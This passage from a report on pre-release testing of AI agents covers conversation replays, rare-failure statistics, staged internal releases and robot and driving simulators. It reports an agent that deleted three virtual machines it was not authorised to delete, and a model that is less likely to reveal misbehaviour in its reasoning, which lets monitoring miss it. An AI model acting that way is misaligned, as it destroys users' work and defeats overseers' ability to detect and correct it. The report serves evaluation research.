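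They offer two explanations. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency that also governs behaviour in dangerous situations, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as made-up facts. Only the first would justify using everyday chats to judge high-stakes risks, but the ranking is consistent with both. The judge was an OpenAI model, so it may have favoured other OpenAI models. A second judge produced nearly the same ranking, but it was also from OpenAI.

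Outside testers can therefore use WildChat to look for common faults in ordinary conversation and to make rough comparisons between models. They can't use it to make precise forecasts, and they can learn little from it about agents. They also can't carry out the fifth step, because only the developer knows the real rates after release.

### Failures too rare to sample

Replaying conversations only finds failures that happen often enough to appear in the sample. If a failure occurs in a proportion *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent conversations is

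1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of 1 million has a 1 − (1 − 10<sup>−7</sup>)<sup>1,000,000</sup>, or about 10%, chance of including at least one case. For a 95% chance, the sample size must be about three divided by the failure rate, which here is 30 million conversations. A product with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures a day, so a rare failure can still hurt people often.

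Seeing a failure once is not enough to estimate its rate. When the team audited GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour, they assumed they would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. On that assumption, they could rule out new kinds more common than about 3 in 100,000. OpenAI puts the method's practical limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages.

Grader errors are a further problem at these rates. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 100,000, a sample of 1 million will contain about ten false alarms and, on average, 0.1 real cases of the once-in-10-million failure. People can check ten flagged conversations by hand, but if nobody does, the forecast will be about 100 times too high.

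Testers can find rare failures more efficiently by sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose the once-in-10-million failure happens only when an agent can delete files, which is the case in 1% of conversations. The failure then happens once in 100,000 of these conversations, so testers need about 300,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it, compared with 30 million from ordinary traffic. Multiplying the failure rate in this group by 0.01 gives the overall rate. With several groups, testers weight each group's failure rate by its share of real use and add the results.

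This works well only if the tester has correctly guessed which conversations are likely to contain failures. Suppose some failures also occur in the other 99% of conversations, from which the tester samples only 100,000. Most samples of that size will contain none of these failures, and the estimate will be too low. If a sample does contain one, it will add 0.99 × 1/100,000, or about 1 in 100,000, to the estimated rate, which is 100 times the true figure. The tester should therefore keep sampling conversations that look safe, and report how uncertain the result is.

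Choosing the risky conversations is itself a research problem. OpenAI's LASER tool combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the data most worth examining. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies methods that include searching for inputs that produce a rare output, then correcting the probability estimate for that search. The paper uses small models and exactly defined sets of inputs. Real conversations have no such definition, so it is harder to calculate how much weight each one should get.

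Reweighting cannot account for situations missing from the old conversations. If a new model is the first that can make bank transfers, no prefix will contain a transfer, so there is nothing to reweight. Testers have to create those situations, using simulated tools or people who try to provoke failures. These tests can show what the model might do, but not how often it will do it after release.

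### Staged releases as field trials

A developer can also run a field trial by giving a new agent to a limited group, monitoring its real work, and comparing that with the simulation before releasing the agent more widely. Unlike a replay, a field trial includes live tools, long tasks, and users who react to what the agent does. OpenAI does this with its own employees.

Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI replayed employees' coding sessions with Sol, the model's largest version, using the tool simulator. The system card reports that Sol took seriously misaligned actions (ones a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to) more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of employees' real use showed an increase of similar size. In one real case, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. When Sol could not find them, it cleared out three others without asking, and may have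 destroyed unsaved work.

The agreement supports using the simulator for coding agents, where WildChat is weakest. But some of the replayed sessions came from employees using an almost finished version of Sol, so the two measurements were not fully independent. A stricter test would use only sessions with the older model and record the forecast before any employee tried the new model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI identified misbehaviour by examining the models' reasoning, but the card also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information there. Some of the drop could therefore come from misbehaviour that was harder to see. Comparing the files and accounts each model changed, without relying on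 its reasoning, would help to settle this. OpenAI also restricted Astra's internal use before making it more widely available to employees.

A staged release can also improve the tests. In a post on models that work for long periods, OpenAI says it paused one model's internal deployment after several incidents and built new tests from the failures. Improvements on those tests then led to safer behaviour when the model returned to real use, which suggests the tests measured something relevant. However, OpenAI also changed the model's training and monitoring during the pause, so the safer behaviour does not show how accurately the tests would predict how often failures occur.

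Unlike typical customers, OpenAI employees often use the highest reasoning setting, which OpenAI suspects makes Sol more likely to persist beyond what the user wanted. OpenAI therefore treats its internal results as evidence about internal risk, not as a direct measure of safety for the public.

A small trial will also miss rare problems. OpenAI estimated that about 0.01% of GPT-5.5's replayed coding turns contained serious misbehaviour. A trial would need about 235,000 independent turns with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate at the usual 5% significance level (7.84 × 0.0003 / 0.0001²). A company testing an agent with 50 customers could learn a lot about confusing instructions and broken tools, but almost nothing about such a change.

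## Testing robots and self-driving cars in simulators

Finding faults through a limited release is riskier when the agent is a robot arm or a car, so simulators matter even more. Developers of these machines can also check a simulator more directly than most testers of web agents can, by running the same *policy* on the same task in simulation and in reality. A policy is the program, usually a neural network, that turns camera images and instructions into movements.

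### How each action changes the next scene

A simulator for a physical agent tracks where everything is and how fast it is moving. It uses this information to render the image that each of the agent's cameras would produce. The agent's policy receives the images and returns an action, such as moving the gripper two centimetres to the left. A physics engine then calculates the result from the objects' shapes, weights and friction, and the simulator renders new images to repeat the cycle.

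Every action changes the next scene, so small mistakes can grow. A robot that nudges a cup may be unable to reach it two seconds later, and a test on stored photographs could not reveal this. A driving simulator also has to move the other road users, and some of them should react to the car, for instance by braking when it pulls out.

Building such a simulator by hand requires matching many details of the real setup. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) simulated a real robot arm that moves toy kitchen items around a table. They measured the positions of the real arm and cameras, covered a simulated table with the texture of the real one, and scanned the room for the background. They used software to make 3D models of about 120 objects, each from a single photograph. They then adjusted the lighting until the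 policies under test did as well as possible in simulation, so they partly fitted the simulator to those policies.

A simulator can look realistic but leave out what makes a robot dangerous. Singh and colleagues imagine a robot that passes a large simulated test and then makes unsafe contact with a real object. The simulated gripper may have yielded more smoothly than a real one, or the simulated clock may have delivered every command exactly on time. One remedy is a *hardware-in-the-loop* test, which connects real parts to a simulated world. In their example, a warehouse robot's real controller and gripper handle a real load inside a guarded cell, while the warehouse around them is simulated. A safety relay trips if the gripper presses too hard. This tests contact and timing, but not what happens when a person approaches the robot.

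### Learned video models

A newer kind of simulator replaces the physics engine with a video model trained on recordings of robots. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team built one from Veo 2, a general video generator, and described it in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). The model takes the current view and the robot's next positions, and generates the frames that should follow. The policy uses these frames to choose its next second of movement. The model generates the views from the robot's four cameras together, tiled in one picture.

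New scenes take little work to make this way. To add a toy to the table, the team describes the change to an image editor, which edits the overhead view, and another version of Veo fills in the other three views. In a hand-built simulator, someone would have to model the toy's shape, weight and stiffness. Cloth and liquids are especially hard to simulate with physics engines.

However, a video model keeps no separate list of the objects on the table, so nothing prevents it from adding one. In one of the team's examples, a new object appears while the gripper is handling something else. A hand-built simulator doesn't add objects this way, though it can also get contact wrong. Contact with small objects is still difficult for the video model, and each test lasted only eight seconds.

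### The same robots in simulation and reality

According to Badithela and colleagues, the 2024 simulator SIMPLER matched the look and movement of real set-ups closely enough to rank robot policies in the same order as real trials. Later studies have tested whether simulated and real rankings agree with more policies and with learned simulators.

The Gemini Robotics team compared eight versions of a policy on a two-armed robot, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained typos or were in another language. People watched the real attempts and the generated videos, and marked each as a success or failure. The simulator's ranking of the policies was close to the real one, but its success rates were lower, so it had relative but not absolute validity. Artefacts in the videos that spoil an otherwise good grasp could explain the low rates.

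The team measured ranking errors with the *mean maximum rank violation*. For each policy, this measure takes the largest difference in real success rate between it and any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it. It then averages these differences over all policies. Suppose three policies really succeed 80%, 60% and 55% of the time, and the simulator swaps the last two. The differences are 0, 5 and 5 percentage points, so the average is about 3.3 points, or 0.033. Swapping two nearly equal policies therefore raises the average only slightly.

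The team also changed the scenes and rebuilt the altered versions on a real table. The study used more than 1,600 real trials in total. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that unfamiliar toys nearby would harm performance least, a coloured cloth would harm it more, and an unfamiliar target object would harm it most. The rank violation was 0.06, and the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but with only four kinds of change, a correlation that large could be due to chance.

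The simulator also exposed hazards that would be risky to stage. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop with scissors still inside when told to shut it. The real robot made the same mistakes when the team repeated the scenes with props. The team gives only a few such examples, which show that the method can find real hazards but not how many of its alarms are false.

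Several newer studies report very high correlations between simulated and real results. *RoboWorld* (2026) used a learned simulator to repeat tests from RoboArena, which ranks robot policies by their real-world performance. Across eight policies, the simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.989, and the simulated tests took 100 hours in total on a single high-end processor. *SimFoundry* (2026), which generates scenes for a conventional simulator, reports an average correlation of 0.911.

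The correlation between simulated and real success rates depends on how much the policies differ. Suppose a simulator's success rates are typically off by 5 points in random directions. If the policies' real success rates have a standard deviation of 30 points, the correlation will be about 0.99. If they have a standard deviation of 3 points, as a group of finalists might, it will be about 0.51. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations on four tasks, including routing a rope and grasping a mug, but it included half-trained versions of the policies, which probably widened the range of success rates and raised the correlations. A developer could use such a simulator to discard weak candidates, but should choose between the last two on a real robot.

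Whether the policies have trained on simulated data also matters. *PolaRiS* (2025) compared six real environments with simulated copies, using 20 real and 50 simulated runs per policy in each. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, but only after each policy had received some extra training on simulated data. When *SimFoundry* ran the same comparison without that training, the correlation for *PolaRiS* was more than 0.59 below *SimFoundry*'s own, which puts it at about 0.32 or less. *SimFoundry* is a rival simulator, but the objection to extra training is sound, because the training changes the policy under test even if it may help the policy cope with the simulator's odd appearance.

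*Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) warns that when developers use a simulated score as a target, even minor differences between simulation and reality can lead them to raise the score without improving the robot. The paper's solution is to generate many varied scenes for a single task instead of copying one real room as exactly as possible, which makes it harder for a policy to exploit the quirks of one scene.

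### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

Testers who don't trust a simulator's success rate can still use the simulator to get more out of a small number of real trials. They run some situations both in reality and in simulation, then run many more in simulation only.

Suppose a robot attempts 50 situations, chosen at random, and succeeds in 35 (70%). In simulation it succeeds in 30 of those 35 and fails in all the others, so its simulated rate is 60%. In a very large number of further simulated situations, it succeeds 56% of the time. The simulator did 4 points better on the 50 paired situations than in general, which suggests that they were slightly too easy. The tester should therefore lower the real result:

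estimate = *Y* + *b*(*F* − *f*) = 70 + 0.75 × (56 − 60) = 67%

Here *Y* is the real average, *f* is the simulated average for the same situations and *F* is the simulated average over the large set. The weight *b* is *r* × *σ*<sub>Y</sub>/*σ*<sub>f</sub>, where *r* is the correlation between the paired results and each *σ* is the standard deviation of one set of results. In this example *r* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.75. The simulator underestimated performance by 10 points on the paired trials, but this does not bias the estimate, because the simulated averages enter the formula only as a difference.

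With *n* paired trials, the variance of the estimate is

(*σ*<sub>Y</sub>²/*n*) × (1 − *r*²)

A correlation of 0.8 leaves 1 − 0.64, or 36%, of the variance that the real trials would have had alone. Reaching the same precision without the simulator would take 50/0.36, or about 139, real trials. The benefit falls quickly at lower correlations:

| Correlation between paired results | Variance left | What 50 paired trials are worth |
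|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10% | 513 real trials |
| 0.8 | 36% | 139 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 67 |
| 0.3 | 91% | 55 |

The calculation assumes that trials are independent and that the paired situations are a random sample from the large simulated set. It also assumes that the tester knows the best weight. Estimating the weight from the same 50 pairs adds a couple of per cent to the variance. Finally, it assumes enough simulated runs that *F* has almost no error. With 500 extra runs instead of an unlimited number, the 50 pairs would give about the same precision as 120 real trials.

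The correlation between individual trials, which is the one that matters here, can be far lower than the correlation between the average scores of different policies. For the copied shops in the first section, the averages almost matched, but 26.8% of paired runs ended differently, which implies a correlation of only about 0.33. With that correlation, adding unlimited single runs on the copies to 50 live runs would give about the same precision as 56 live runs alone. Averaging several runs of each task on the copy would help, because it removes some of the randomness in the agent's own behaviour.

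Badithela and colleagues used a stricter version of this method, called SureSim, to estimate a robot's average score, with partial credit for a successful grasp. They tested a policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate, and π0, a general-purpose policy with extra training on seven objects. In each case they used 60 paired results and 700 to 2,100 further simulated ones.

| Policy | Real score | Simulated score, same cases | Correlation | Real trials saved |
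|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, on many objects | 0.246 | 0.188 | 0.70 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.825 | 0.820 | 0.59 | over 20% |
| π0, without the hardest position | 0.983 | 0.932 | −0.05 | none |

In the second row, the averages agree almost perfectly, but the simulator was only moderately good at predicting which attempts would go well. In the third row, the real robot nearly always succeeded, so there was little variation to predict. SureSim always subtracts the full simulated score instead of choosing the best weight, which doubled the variance in this case.

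SureSim saves fewer real trials than the formula predicts. With a correlation of 0.70 and 700 extra simulations, 60 pairs should be equivalent to about 110 real trials, but the actual saving of 25% makes them equivalent to only about 80. The gap is mostly because SureSim's error bars are valid for samples of any size, whereas the formula comes from a method called control variates, whose error bars can be too narrow when there are few pairs. For the tomato policy, each real result was also an average over five attempts, so the 60 pairs took 300 attempts on the robot.

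The study also shows how easily a tester can break the assumption about random samples. The extra simulated objects came from a public library because nobody had 3D copies of thousands of real toys. With four starting positions, π0 scored 0.820 on the simulated copies of the real objects but 0.772 on the library objects. Correcting the library score by the gap between the real and simulated scores gives about 0.78, but the robot's real score on the objects in the study was 0.825. More simulated runs would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the real score.

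### Scenario tests for self-driving cars

Car makers cannot collect paired trials of crashes, which are the events that matter most. They instead rely on *scenarios*, descriptions of traffic situations with values that the tester can vary.

A simulator can run thousands of combinations of speed, gap and road surface to find the limits within which a self-driving car can avoid a collision. For example, a self-driving car is travelling at 25 metres a second when another car pulls in ahead at a steady 15, so the gap closes at 10 metres a second. If the system takes half a second to react, the gap shrinks by 5 metres before the car brakes. The car must then slow by 10 metres a second before the rest of the gap closes, which requires a deceleration of 10²/(2 × (gap − 5)). This is 3.3 metres per second squared for an initial gap of 20 metres and 10 for a gap of 10 metres. If the car can manage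 8, it will avoid a collision whenever the initial gap is more than about 11.3 metres.

A small error in the simulated sensors changes the limit, even if the simulated brakes and steering are perfect. If the sensors detect the other car 0.2 seconds earlier than real ones would, the limit drops to about 9.3 metres, and the software passes some tests that would end in a collision on the road.

### How regulators judge a driving simulator

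The first worldwide rules for automated driving cover assessment of the simulator itself. A United Nations forum on vehicle regulations adopted them on 24 June 2026 as Global Technical Regulation No. 26, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). US road safety regulator NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists the draft's contents, which include the test environment the manufacturer used, a *safety case* (a documented argument that the car is safe enough) and monitoring after release. Manufacturers must combine virtual tests with tests on a track and on real roads, according to *ADS* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. Draft guidance listed on the same site divides the situations to cover into normal driving, critical events and system failures.

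The rules do not yet bind manufacturers everywhere. Countries that signed the underlying agreement are expected to start bringing the regulation into national law unless they give notice that they cannot. A companion regulation on approving vehicles, provisionally No. 185, was still pending in early December 2026. According to the official notice from the United Nations (2026), the companion regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of 30 July.

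UN News (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet "strict credibility criteria". For example, an amendment proposed in June, available on GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations. A simulator might be suitable for testing how a car responds to vehicles cutting in on dry motorways, but not to pedestrians in fog.

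Manufacturers also need evidence for each part of the system. TechWorks' *Guidelines for the creation of a sensor model simulation handbook* (2026) describes a handbook that shows whether a simulated sensor is credible in the simulator that uses it. The industry body expects similar documents for every other part. In the cut-in example, a handbook that compared detection times in simulation and on a track could have revealed the 0.2-second error.

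Finally, an assessor can repeat some of the tests. In April, the engineering society SAE proposed wording, also on GlobalAutoRegs, that would let assessors ask a manufacturer for additional scenarios and use *confirmatory tests* to check whether the manufacturer's own testing was accurate. The proposal exempts tests in real traffic, which nobody can repeat exactly.

A few confirmatory tests can show that a simulator is bad but not that it is good. If track and simulator agree on the outcome of 20 randomly chosen scenarios, they could still disagree in up to about 14% of all scenarios (1 − 0.05<sup>1/20</sup>, at 95% confidence). Most random scenarios are also easy, so the vehicle would pass both on the track and in the simulator even if the simulator's sensor model were faulty. An assessor will learn more from scenarios close to the limit, such as a gap of 10 or 11 metres in the cut-in example,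 where a small error changes the outcome. Some random scenarios are still needed to estimate how often the simulator is wrong overall.
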